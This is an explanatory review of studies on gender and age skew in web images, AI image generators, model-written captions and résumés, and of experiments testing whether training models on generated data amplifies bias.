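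The researchers calculated celebrities' true ages from their birth dates and the dates of the photographs. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 5.35 years younger in Google Images. Errors in guessing ages from faces therefore cannot fully explain the gap, although celebrities do not represent ordinary workers well. Women were also about five years younger than men in UTK, a dataset that developers use to train face recognition.

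The comparison with the workforce is less exact. US statistics don't give ages by gender for each occupation, so the researchers matched 867 categories to five broad industries. In sales, women in the workforce were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, but men looked older in the images. Production and services showed the same reversal. However, the image averages weight every occupation equally, while the statistics weight occupations by number of workers, so some of the difference may come from the mix of jobs.

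Guilbeault and colleagues also report that the age gap is largest in occupations with high status and pay. The correlations are between 0.04 and 0.11, so status and pay explain at most about 1% of the variation in the gap.

In an experiment with 459 people, some participants searched Google for a picture of an occupation and then estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Compared with people who had searched for unrelated things such as apples, those who picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who picked a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so their choices may partly reflect what they already believed.

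### Résumés written by a language model

The 2025 study also tested whether a language model's output reflects the same assumption about age. In June 2024 the researchers used ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini model, to generate résumés for 54 occupations. They supplied 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, and generated 20 résumés for every combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in total.

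On average, the applicants the model invented for female names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those it invented for male names. The requests were otherwise identical, so the names caused the difference. When the model chose the applicant's gender, the men were 1.3 years older than the women on average. A model trained on these résumés would learn that women have less experience than men in the same job.

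The researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. Scores rose with applicants' age, by 0.04 points more per year for men than for women. Over 20 years, that difference adds up to 0.8 points, which matters only when candidates are nearly tied. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Older applicants usually have more experience, so age itself may not explain their higher scores.

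### Comparing the audits

The three search audits all found fewer women than the workforce statistics would predict.

| Audit | Date of images | Who or what assigned gender | Women in the images | Women in the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 2013 | Three people per image | about 45% | 50% |
| Lam and colleagues | 2018 | Face classifier | 40% | 46% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) | 2020 | Three people per face | 42.5% | 46% |

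The first row is an estimate for a job with equal numbers of women and men, and the others are averages over many jobs. The gaps are only 3.5 to 6 points, but they are all in the same direction over seven years and with two ways of assigning gender, so a labelling error is unlikely to explain all of them. IdenProf is far more skewed than these collections, with 19.4% women. However, several of its ten professions employ mostly men, so the percentage of women in its images is closer to their share of the workforce in those jobs than to 50%.

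Whether women are over- or underrepresented in pictures of a job can depend on the baseline. Women made up 9% of the people in Pew's pictures of plumbers, which is 7 points above their share of plumbers in the workforce and 41 points below an equal share. In the pictures of chief executives, women were below both baselines. Pew also ran searches for 18 countries and found, for example, that 84% of the people in Japanese results for "nurse" were women. It could not say whether that was too many or too few, because it lacked matching workforce data for all the countries.

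All three search audits rely on inferred gender. The labellers in the 2024 study could answer "non-binary" but did so in only 2% of judgements, which the researchers excluded. The gender labels for the celebrity images in the 2025 study come from public biographies instead.

The audits' results also depend on which searches the researchers chose. *Perceptions in Pixels* criticises this line of research for relying on hand-selected queries, such as job titles, which cover a narrow part of what people search for. The results may not hold for images that enter a dataset in other ways.

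All three search audits collected their images before AI image generators came into wide use, so the skew they found came from how people took, published and ranked pictures.

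## How generated text and images enter later training sets

People now publish AI-generated pictures of workers on the kinds of web pages that the search audits sampled, and language models generate much of the text around those pictures. The effect on a later dataset depends on how skewed this material is and how much of it developers collect and keep.

### Pictures of workers from image generators

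People in generated images have no gender, only features that viewers read as female or male, so in *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) grouped images by appearance instead of labelling them. They prompted three early image generators for people described by 68 combinations of gender and ethnicity, and sorted the 2,040 results into 24 clusters of similar images. They then generated portraits for 146 occupations and checked which cluster each portrait resembled most.

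The table divides the occupations into fifths by the share of each occupation's US workers who are women. The last three columns show how many portraits fell into clusters that came largely from prompts for women.

| Occupations | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
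| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce's gender split in the jobs most dominated by one gender, but showed too few women in balanced jobs. DALL-E 2 showed too few women across all jobs. The clusters are only a rough stand-in for gender, but a captioning model ranked the image generators in the same order. Among captions that mentioned a gender, 38% described women for Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2.

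Two image generators from the same period can differ widely in how often they show women. For *The Digital Mirror* (2025), Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala made over 750 images with DALL-E 3 and Ideogram in March and April 2024, using occupations from Finnish labour statistics. Outside a separate test of students and professors, women appeared in 39 of 311 usable images from DALL-E 3 (13%) and 153 of 291 from Ideogram (53%). In jobs where women hold 40–60% of positions, the shares were 3% for DALL-E 3 and 48% for Ideogram. Each generator made only four images per job, so the results are informative for groups of jobs but not for single ones.

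Ideogram's pictures roughly matched the workforce's balance of women and men but portrayed them differently. Nearly three quarters of the women were smiling, compared with a third of the men. Wrinkles or grey hair appeared on 45% of the men and 19% of the women, the same pattern that Guilbeault and colleagues found in online photographs.

Later versions of an image generator are not always less skewed. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared 2,000 pictures from each of four Stable Diffusion models, covering 20 occupations. Men appeared in 77.0% of the pictures from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from version 3 Medium. Even in the ten jobs that the study classes as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures across the four models showed men. For example, women make up 82% of US social workers but 22% of those that version 2.1 generated.

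A face classifier assigned gender in this study, and one researcher who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 48. The check was small, but errors would have to be far more common to explain a skew this large. Smaller differences between generators warrant more caution. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared 21,140 images from five generators and found that standard automated measures only partly matched people's ratings.

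The wording of a prompt can also affect how often generated images show men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali, 2026) used Midjourney to make two pictures for each of 67 occupations. One prompt named the job, such as "doctor", and the other described it, such as "someone who helps people in hospital". Men appeared in 82.1% of the first set and 65.7% of the second. With one picture per prompt, a change in any single occupation could be chance, but 13 occupations changed from a man to a woman and only two changed the other way.

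Generated images can also skew towards women. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six open image models on hospital jobs. All of them showed every nurse as a woman and most surgeons as men, but FLUX.1-dev showed mostly women in most roles. Adding "corporate" to a prompt produced more men, and adding "beautiful" produced more women.

Prompts that mention no job can also produce demographically skewed images. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images from prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced mostly women and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 mostly men, while over 96% of the people from both appeared white. If a dataset mixed images from both models, the gender skews would partly cancel out, but the racial skew would remain.

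### Published pages and pictures

Large image datasets usually begin with scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. The nonprofit LAION, for example, extracted 5.86 billion image-text pairs from pages in Common Crawl. The text came from the short descriptions that websites attach to their images. Generated images enter such a dataset when people post them online and a crawler collects them along with photographs.

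Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, treat the result as a mixture. Let *α* be the generated share of the images, *r* the share of women in the photographs and *g* the share of women in the generated images. The share of women in the dataset is then:

(1 − *α*) × *r* + *α* × *g*

Suppose a quarter of a dataset's images are generated and the rest are photographs in which 42.5% of the people are women, as in the Google images from 2020. If women are 23.6% of the people in the generated images, the average for the four Stable Diffusion models, their share of the whole dataset is 37.8%. If they are 52.6%, as in Ideogram's images, it is 45.0%. These studies covered different jobs, so the results are only an illustration, but they show why the amount of generated material alone doesn't determine whether women's share rises or falls.

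Chen and colleagues assumed in their simulation that people write prompts like captions and want the same kinds of pictures that are already online. Actual users can specify a gender, and they choose which results to publish. If they favour a job's majority gender, as participants in Kay and colleagues' experiment did, the published pictures will be more skewed than the generator's full output.

People can't reliably remove generated images by eye. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which participants did only slightly better than guessing.

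### Captions and labels written by models

Even a dataset of real photographs can contain generated text. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes training captions generated by a model that had learned from Facebook and Instagram videos. The captions were repetitive, so the developers had a Llama model reword them. Compared with captions written by users, the generated ones made the new models better at finding content from a description but worse at classifying videos, so developers have a practical reason to use them, at least for search.

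A generated caption can add a gender that the original text left out. In *Stable Bias*, the captioning model used a gendered word in 97.7% of its captions and "person" in fewer than 1%, and it never described anyone as non-binary. If such a model captions a dark silhouette of a firefighter, it will probably write "man", and the dataset then gains another example that pairs firefighters with men. The model in the study was an early one trained on COCO, where men far outnumber women, so newer models may use gendered words less often.

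Models can also check each other's captions. Girrbach and colleagues had models describe the individual people in LAION-400M. To choose a captioning model, they used GPT-5.1 to compare four models' descriptions of 500 of these people and judge which were better. All four models sometimes described things that weren't there. If the judging model shares a stereotype with the captioning model, the check is unlikely to catch it.

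*TextTeacher* (2026), which uses captions to train image models, warns that bias can pass from the captioning model's training data into the captions and then into the new model's internal representations. An audit that counts the women and men in the photographs would not detect this bias.

### Data generated for training

Developers also generate training data on purpose, but they seldom disclose how much. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that the description accompanying Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, mentions synthetic data without giving an amount.

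One common use is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. In its simplest form, the small model trains on the large model's answers to many prompts. All the text in this stage is generated (*α* = 1), so no human-written examples dilute the large model's skew. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists bias amplification and model collapse among the risks of training on generated data.

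Developers have much more control over data they generate themselves than over scraped pages. When Kamali and colleagues didn't specify a gender, 73.9% of the pictures they generated showed men. For the dataset they released, they asked for one woman and one man in each of 64 occupations, which gave equal shares. They built the dataset to study how people perceive generated images, but a developer could balance training data in the same way. Equal numbers don't guarantee equal portrayal, however, as Ideogram's pictures of smiling women show.

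### The route through people

Generated material can also influence a dataset without entering it. Someone who sees mostly male engineers in generated pictures may come to expect engineers to be men. That expectation may then affect how they write about engineers, which photographs they choose and how they label ambiguous faces. Because a person produced the new text or label, software that detects AI text will not detect this influence.

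In Kay and colleagues' experiment with search results, pictures had a weight of about 7% in people's later estimates, which supports the first step. If generated pictures had the same influence, someone who believed that women made up half of an occupation and then saw a set of pictures with 13% women would lower their estimate by about 2.6 percentage points. Repeated exposure could have a larger effect, or the effect could fade between exposures. The experiment didn't test whether changed beliefs affect what people write or how they label data, so the evidence for this route as a whole is weaker than for the others.

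### How much of the web is AI-generated

The best estimate of AI text on the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. By the final snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

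| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

A site is central if many other well-connected sites link to it. The least central group consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and the most central includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The difference in AI text between these groups barely changes when the researchers compare pages with the same mix of languages, lengths and web domains. If someone collected a new version of *Bias in Bios* today, the biographies from small-business sites would probably include more AI text than those from universities.

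AI detectors make two kinds of error, and the researchers corrected for both. Let *F* be the share of human-written pages that a detector wrongly flags and *S* the share of AI pages that it correctly flags. If the true share of AI pages is *t*, the detector flags *t* × *S* + (1 − *t*) × *F* of all pages. Rearranging gives:

*t* = (share flagged − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

To estimate *F*, Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector on pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. A stronger commercial detector flagged only two of the 20,100 early pages they tested with it, which suggests that the main detector's flags were mistakes.

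They estimated *S* from collections of text known to come from AI. The main detector flagged about 72.5% of English text written entirely by AI. If it flagged 27% of English-only pages, the formula would give (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 33%. The actual calculation also combines two detectors on pages with English text, lets error rates vary between types of page, and includes the uncertainty about those rates in the final estimate.

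The result for non-English pages is less certain. The detector found only 36% of the AI text in the multilingual test, which used models from around 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages the researchers had no test data for. On English pages, the two detectors tend to miss the same AI text, which would make the estimate too low.

He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted websites instead of pages. They found that sites with mostly machine-written English prose made up 20.9% of sites archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They consider this a minimum because their detector misses text from the newest models. Both studies used Common Crawl and shared a detection method, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be.

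There doesn't appear to be a comparable estimate for images. The text figures can't substitute for one, because generated text and generated images may appear on different pages.

### From the web to a training set

The 24% figure is a share of pages, not of the text in a training set. It counts a long page and a short one equally, but a model trains on more text from the long page. It also includes human-written pages that AI only edited, which may still describe the same people in the same roles. Developers can change the share of AI text by adding books and computer code, repeating sources they trust, or including older snapshots. Pooling equal numbers of pages from 2019 and August 2026 would roughly halve the share, while adding synthetic data would raise it.

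Developers also discard most of what they scrape. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and colleagues started with 50.3 million recent pages, of which 32.0% had enough English text for the study. Applying the quality rules of Dolma, a dataset for training language models, left 27.1% of the original pages. These rules reject text with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. Fluent AI prose would usually pass, so the filters could increase its share of the remaining text.

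Filters can unintentionally change the demographic mix of a dataset. For example, if a collection has 400 pictures of women and 600 of men, and a filter keeps 10% of the pictures of women and 5% of those of men, that leaves 40 of women and 30 of men. The share of women rises from 40% to 57%.

Taylor and colleagues found such a difference in the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how attractive a picture is. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first versions on them. Taylor and colleagues examined which of these images scored at least 6.5, a stricter cutoff that leaves about 625,000 images and that researchers often use to refine image generators.

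The audit compared how often each word appeared in the captions of high-scoring images with how often it would appear by chance. Captions mentioning women appeared more often than expected, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people less often. In the high-scoring set, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 102 used "gay", 20 "lesbian" and nine "transgender", and none used "non-binary". The filter also favoured captions mentioning Christians and Hindus over those mentioning Jews and Muslims. These counts cover only people whose captions name their group, so they don't measure the overall share of women in the pictures.

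The predictor's preferences may partly reflect the taste of the people whose scores were used to train it. Taylor and colleagues traced those scores mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Researchers also use the predictor to judge generated images, so the same taste can influence both which photographs a model learns from and which of its outputs people consider good.

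Other filters can work against women. Luccioni and colleagues report that when the developers of DALL-E 2 removed explicit images from its training data, the model's bias increased and they had to add a correction. This could happen if more of the explicit images showed women, since removing those images would leave a larger share of men. Filters for rare content can also remove minority groups. The makers of CC3M, a set of about three million captioned images, dropped any person, place or thing that appeared fewer than 100 times.

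An aesthetic filter can favour women even though image generators show so many men at work. If most of the extra pictures of women are fashion portraits, women's share of the total rises while pictures of engineers still show mostly men.

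## The view that repeated training on model output makes bias worse

Some researchers expect the skew that generated material can introduce into a training dataset to grow with each generation of models. Each model learns its predecessor's mistakes as correct answers, so small errors can add up if they are in the same direction. Suppose each classifier in a series misses 2% of the female surgeons its predecessor recognised and never recovers any. After 40 rounds, the classifier would recognise about 45% (0.98⁴⁰) of those the first one did. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the argument depends on evidence that real errors tend to disadvantage the same group. The best evidence comes from two experiments, one with images and one with biographies.

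### Classifiers that learn from earlier classifiers' labels

In 2024, Wyllie and colleagues built chains of models on four image datasets and measured accuracy and bias at each generation. Two of the datasets contain digits, which have no demographic groups, so the researchers coloured every digit red or green and treated the colours as groups. The classifiers labelled each digit low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and the researchers treated one of these labels as favourable. Green digits made up 70% of the favourable class and 30% of the other. A classifier could therefore use colour as a shortcut, much as an occupation classifier can use gender.

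The chain of classifiers works as follows:

1. An image generator and a labelling model learn from the original dataset.
2. The generator produces images, the labelling model labels them, and the first classifier learns from the result.
3. The same generator produces more images, the first classifier labels them, and a second classifier learns from those labels.
4. Each later classifier learns from its predecessor's labels in the same way.

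The generator stayed the same throughout, so any change after the first classifier came from the labels. The researchers tested every classifier on real images with their original labels, because comparing its output with the previous classifier's labels would have hidden the damage.

On both sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations, and the gaps between the colours grew. On digits from photographs of house numbers, the demographic parity difference and the equalised odds difference each rose by roughly 20 percentage points.

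The researchers also used FairFace, a set of face photographs roughly balanced by gender and across seven racial categories. The classifiers predicted gender, and the researchers compared their errors across race and age. Accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, while the equalised odds difference rose by about 20 points.

That fall in accuracy is smaller than it sounds, because a random guess between two genders is right about half the time. The labelling model, which had learned from real photographs, was right 88% of the time. Most of the loss therefore came before the loop began, when the first classifier learned from generated faces instead of real ones. The later growth in bias is better evidence of the loop's effect, because the generator no longer changed.

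### Generators that learn from earlier generators' images

In a second set of chains, the generator changed too. The first generator was trained on the original images, and each later one on the output of the generator before it. Each new classifier was trained on the latest generator's images, with labels from the previous classifier.

| Dataset | What the generated images became | Effect on the mix |
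|---|---|---|
| Coloured handwritten digits | Shapes like an 8 | High digits rose from 50% to about 80%, with the colours still roughly balanced |
| Coloured house numbers | Shapes like a 3 | Green low digits rose from 42% to about 60% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Women whom the labelling model rated unattractive | Men fell from 42% to 0% |
| FairFace | Badly degraded faces | The gender balance held |

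The celebrity faces are the most extreme case. Men vanished even though they made up 42% of the original images, so a group doesn't have to be rare to disappear. The handwritten digits show that a loop can also create an imbalance, because the original data had equal numbers of high and low digits.

The results don't support the stronger claim that a loop always enlarges the existing majority. Most of the celebrities in the original data were labelled "attractive", but the generated faces moved towards "unattractive". In FairFace, quality collapsed but the gender balance did not. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which group will dominate. The results also don't show that loops work against women in particular, since in the celebrity chain men disappeared from the output.

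To isolate the effect of passing labels from one classifier to the next, the researchers then had the original labelling model label every generation's digit images. Compared with this setup, passing labels down kept accuracy 10–20 percentage points higher, because each classifier could adapt to the increasingly distorted images. But it also made the gaps between colours much larger, by about 60 points on the handwritten digits.

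The classifiers that learned from their predecessors eventually gave the favourable answer only to green digits, so a correlation in the original data had become the only thing they used to decide. This is the clearest support for the view that loops strengthen bias. The classifiers that learned from the original labelling model eventually gave every digit the favourable answer, which made them useless even though they had almost no gap between colours.

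### Mixing in real data

Most of these chains used only examples generated by the immediately preceding models, which the researchers call a worst case. A dataset collected from the web still contains much human work, since only about 24% of pages had AI text in August 2026.

Wyllie and colleagues therefore repeated the handwritten-digit experiments with an even mix of real and generated examples. They assumed that people whom a classifier treats badly stop contributing data, so they selected real examples to match the previous classifier's pattern of answers instead of sampling at random. Even under this unfavourable assumption, the classifiers performed far better than those trained on generated examples alone, and the generators collapsed much more slowly.

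They also varied the share of generated images in each generator's training data, from none to 90%. As the share rose, accuracy generally fell further and the gaps between colours grew. However, accuracy declined somewhat even when every generator learned only from original images, because the labels still came from earlier classifiers. Developers who keep real photographs but let models caption them could face the same problem.

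The speed of the decline probably doesn't carry over to current systems. The experiments used variational autoencoders, a simple type of image generator that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. These produced such poor faces that classifiers learned little from even the first generation. A better generator would preserve more detail, although its labels could still pass on a shortcut such as colour. The digit results are fairly reliable, because the researchers repeated the experiments from different random starting points and reported the variation. They also tested a form of corrective sampling, which reduced the bias in some chains.

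### A language model that learns from its own biographies

Proskurina and colleagues tested a similar loop with text in August 2026. They took 27,752 human-written biographies from *Bias in Bios*, balanced across the 28 occupations but not between women and men, and used them to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model with about half a billion parameters. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

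They compared two ways of generating the biographies:

- In *seeded* generation, the model receives the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written biography and continues it.
- In *few-shot* generation, the model receives three human-written examples from an occupation and writes a whole new biography.

Biographies in this set average 78 tokens, so the model wrote about 52% of the seeded text and humans wrote the rest. The model wrote all of the few-shot biographies. The researchers chose settings that made the seeded text similar to human writing in meaning and variety of vocabulary, so the test doesn't depend on deliberately crude output.

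They also compared two training regimes. In the *recursive* regime, each round continues training the model from the previous round, so changes build up in the model as well as the data. In the *iterative* regime, each round starts from the same earlier model, and only the newly generated biographies carry over. In both regimes, each round's biographies replace the previous ones.

To measure bias, the researchers gave the models human-written biographies held back from training. For each biography, a model chose between the correct occupation and one related alternative, such as attorney or paralegal. The table shows the typical true positive rate gap across the 28 occupations (the square root of the average squared gap), in percentage points.

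| Training text and regime | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, recursive | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Seeded, iterative | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Few-shot, iterative | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

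In the seeded recursive run, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 points, an increase of nearly half. The last row is a control in which the model kept training on the original human biographies. The paper numbers the control's first training as round 1, but the other runs start from the model that training produced, so the table shifts the control's results one column to the left.

The control, which repeated the training on human biographies, gives much stronger evidence that generated text widens the gap. Without it, the extra training alone could explain the increase. Training on human biographies for the first time did raise the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2 points, but training on them again didn't raise it further. All 20 results from generated text are higher than every result from the control.

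In the seeded recursive run, the gap was also larger after five rounds than at the start in 20 of the 28 occupations. The model recognised male attorneys 20.5 points more often than female ones at the start, and 49 points more often by the end. The only alternative for an attorney was "paralegal", so the model mislabelled a much larger share of female attorneys than male ones as paralegals. Among paralegals, it recognised women more often, and that gap widened from 21.2 to 26.9 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found the same confusion in 2019, when their classifier labelled some male paralegals as attorneys.

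Proskurina and colleagues argue that the loop reinforces associations already in the data instead of adding random noise. The results for attorneys, paralegals and nurses fit this claim. Among nurses, the gap in women's favour rose from 8.8 to 42.8 points. The results for surgeons and rappers don't fit, because both occupations are mostly male but the gaps in men's favour shrank or disappeared. Attorneys, nurses and pastors also dominate the combined figure, accounting for 57% of the sum of the squares in the final round.

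The seeded runs also complicate the finding that real data slows the damage, because the gap grew even though nearly half of the training text in every round was human-written. One possible reason is that the human-written half contained only openings, so the model had to learn from its own text how a biography continues, including which achievements and duties follow "she" or "he". In the image experiments, the real half consisted of complete examples.

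### Whether fairness fails before quality

Proskurina and colleagues claim that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, a result they call "fairness collapse". Part of their evidence is that *perplexity* fell from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded recursive run while the gap grew. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

The fall in perplexity is weak evidence that quality held up, because the researchers calculated it on the text the model had just trained on. From the first round, that text was partly the model's own output, which is easier for it to predict. A model that wrote the same sentence every time would score very well. Perplexity also fell in the control, from 16.07 to 12.01, as the model trained repeatedly on the same human biographies.

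The general knowledge test MMLU is a better check because its questions are unrelated to the biographies. Its results support the claim in the first round, when the MMLU score barely changed while the gap rose in both seeded runs, by 2.7 points in the recursive run and 4.3 in the iterative one.

The later rounds of the recursive run are harder to interpret. The largest increase in the gap, from 15.9 to 20.4 points, came in the fourth round. By then the MMLU score had fallen to 33.8, so the model had lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A developer who tracked MMLU would already have seen a serious problem.

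However, the control suggests that generated text caused little of that decline, because the score was 34.6 after the same amount of training on human biographies. Training repeatedly on a small set of short biographies seems to have damaged the model's general knowledge, whether people or a model wrote them. The MMLU score therefore can't show when model collapse began in this run. The comparison also strengthens the finding about bias, because the two models had nearly equal MMLU scores but gaps of 20.4 points after training on generated text and 12.6 after training on human text.

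In the few-shot recursive run, the gap rose and then returned close to its starting value, which contradicts the idea that bias keeps growing. By then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing, and its accuracy on the occupation task had fallen from 80% to 72%.

The smaller gap is probably a result of this damage. Among attorneys, the gap fell from 43.8 points in the second round to 0.2 in the fifth. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer has little or no gap between women and men. The digit classifiers that gave every digit the favourable answer had no gap for the same reason.

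Two other measures of stereotyping gave mixed results. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and its score is the share of pairs in which a model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability. In the seeded recursive run, this share fell from 57.8% to 55.6% overall, after rising to 61.3% in the first round. SoFA, which measures how much the likelihood of stereotypical statements depends on the gender they mention, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The control has no scores for either measure, so something other than generated text may have caused the increase in SoFA.

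The paper's sample biographies also suggest that some quality problems appeared early. The model's first-round continuation of a human-written biography of a dietitian included invented credentials and ended with "Read more on Last.fm" and a copyright notice. One example can't show how common such errors were, but neither perplexity on the training text nor a multiple-choice test would reliably detect them.

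The results therefore don't establish that fairness always fails first. Bias and quality can also diverge without repeated training on model output. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, followed the Pythia family of language models through ordinary training and found that gender bias could emerge suddenly and didn't always follow performance. If they had stopped training the 6.9-billion-parameter model earlier, it would have scored 92.5% better on fairness and lost only 1.7% of its accuracy on a word-prediction test.

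### How certain the text results are

Proskurina and colleagues report one result for each round, with no repeated runs or error bars. The control used no generated text, yet its gap varied within a range of 1.9 points, which gives a rough idea of random variation. The 6.2-point increase is well outside that range, but the 2.7-point increase in the first recursive round is much less certain.

Results for single occupations are even less stable. In the seeded recursive run, the gap for people who work as models went from 21 points in women's favour in the fourth round to 24 points in men's favour in the fifth. Such swings can move the combined figure, so small differences between rounds or regimes may be due to chance.

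This uncertainty matters for the claim that bias grows with *each* round. In the seeded iterative run, almost all of the increase came in the first round, and the gap was about the same in the fifth. That pattern fits a single jump caused by switching to generated text better than it fits steady growth. The few-shot iterative run comes closest to steady growth, with a rise from 16.4 to 19.7 points by the fourth round.

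The researchers also conclude that restarting from the same model weakens the effect. The highest gaps in the seeded runs fit this conclusion, at 18.3 points in the iterative regime and 20.4 in the recursive one. But the few-shot runs ended with a larger gap in the iterative regime, 18.9 points compared with 13.5, although the recursive model's collapse probably explains its low figure.

The experiment used one very small model and English biographies with two gender labels. Proskurina and colleagues caution that much larger models may behave differently, but larger models aren't necessarily less biased. Patel and colleagues found that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model made more assumptions about gender than the 160-million-parameter one, even when a sentence left the person's gender open. How developers select generated text could matter more than model size. The experiment didn't filter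 out poor or stereotyped biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that filtering could substantially change both the bias and the collapse.

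## The view that generated data does not reliably make bias worse

In most of the experiments that found growing gaps, each model learned entirely or largely from the output of earlier models. Other researchers doubt that ordinary datasets behave this way, for two reasons. A generator may be no more skewed than the photographs or text its output replaces, in which case the replacement changes little. Developers also rarely discard human data, which keeps pulling each new model back towards the original. On this view, generated data can worsen bias, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

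### Replacing photographs with generated images

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a growing share of the photographs in a training set with generated images. They used two sets of captioned photographs: CC3M, from which they could still download 2,772,289 images, and the smaller COCO. They had Stable Diffusion generate a replacement for each photograph from its original caption. They then replaced a random 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of the photographs, and trained new models on each version. The captions stayed the same, so any consistent difference between versions came from the images.

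The researchers trained OpenCLIP on CC3M. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with descriptions. They gave it captions of real photographs and recorded how often the right photograph was among its first five results, with separate scores by gender, age, skin tone and ethnicity. They repeated the experiment three times and averaged the scores.

The researchers trained two captioning models, ClipCap and Transformer, on COCO and measured *leakage* in their captions. They masked words that reveal a person's gender or skin tone, then trained a classifier to guess the attribute from the rest of the caption. The leakage score is the classifier's score on the model's captions minus its score on human captions. A positive score means the model has strengthened a stereotype.

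The columns show the share of generated images in the training data. The search gaps are in percentage points, and those for age are measured between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups.

| Measure | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap in search | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Age gap in search | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Skin-tone gap in search | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
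| Skin-tone leakage, ClipCap | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Skin-tone leakage, Transformer | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

When trained only on photographs, OpenCLIP found the right picture for 6.9% of captions about men and 5.7% of captions about women. When it was trained only on generated images, the figure was 5.1% for both. This closed the gender gap, but accuracy fell for both groups. The version trained on 60% generated images is better evidence for this view, because both groups scored 7.1%, higher than either had with photographs alone.

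The age gap grew. Photographs of adults became harder to find, with their score falling from 6.3% to 4.2%, while the score for seniors started and ended at 9.1%. Skin-tone leakage nearly tripled in ClipCap, but in Transformer it dipped and then returned to its starting level.

Chen and colleagues describe the skin-tone gap in search as unchanged, but it widened somewhat in OpenCLIP, which retrieved photographs of lighter-skinned people 1.3 times as often as those of darker-skinned people at the start and 1.5 times as often at the end. They saw no clear trend in half of their OpenCLIP comparisons. Gender mistakes in captions fell from 5.0% to 4.1% in ClipCap and rose from 11.0% to 13.2% in Transformer.

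These results are good evidence against the claim that generated images always increase bias, but weaker evidence that the effect is small, because the models performed poorly and some groups were tiny. On a standard test, OpenCLIP put the right picture in its first five results only 17% of the time, even when trained only on photographs. The original CLIP learned from about 400 million images, far more than CC3M contains. The CC3M test set has only 16 photographs of people labelled Middle Eastern, so one photograph can change that group's score by 6 points.

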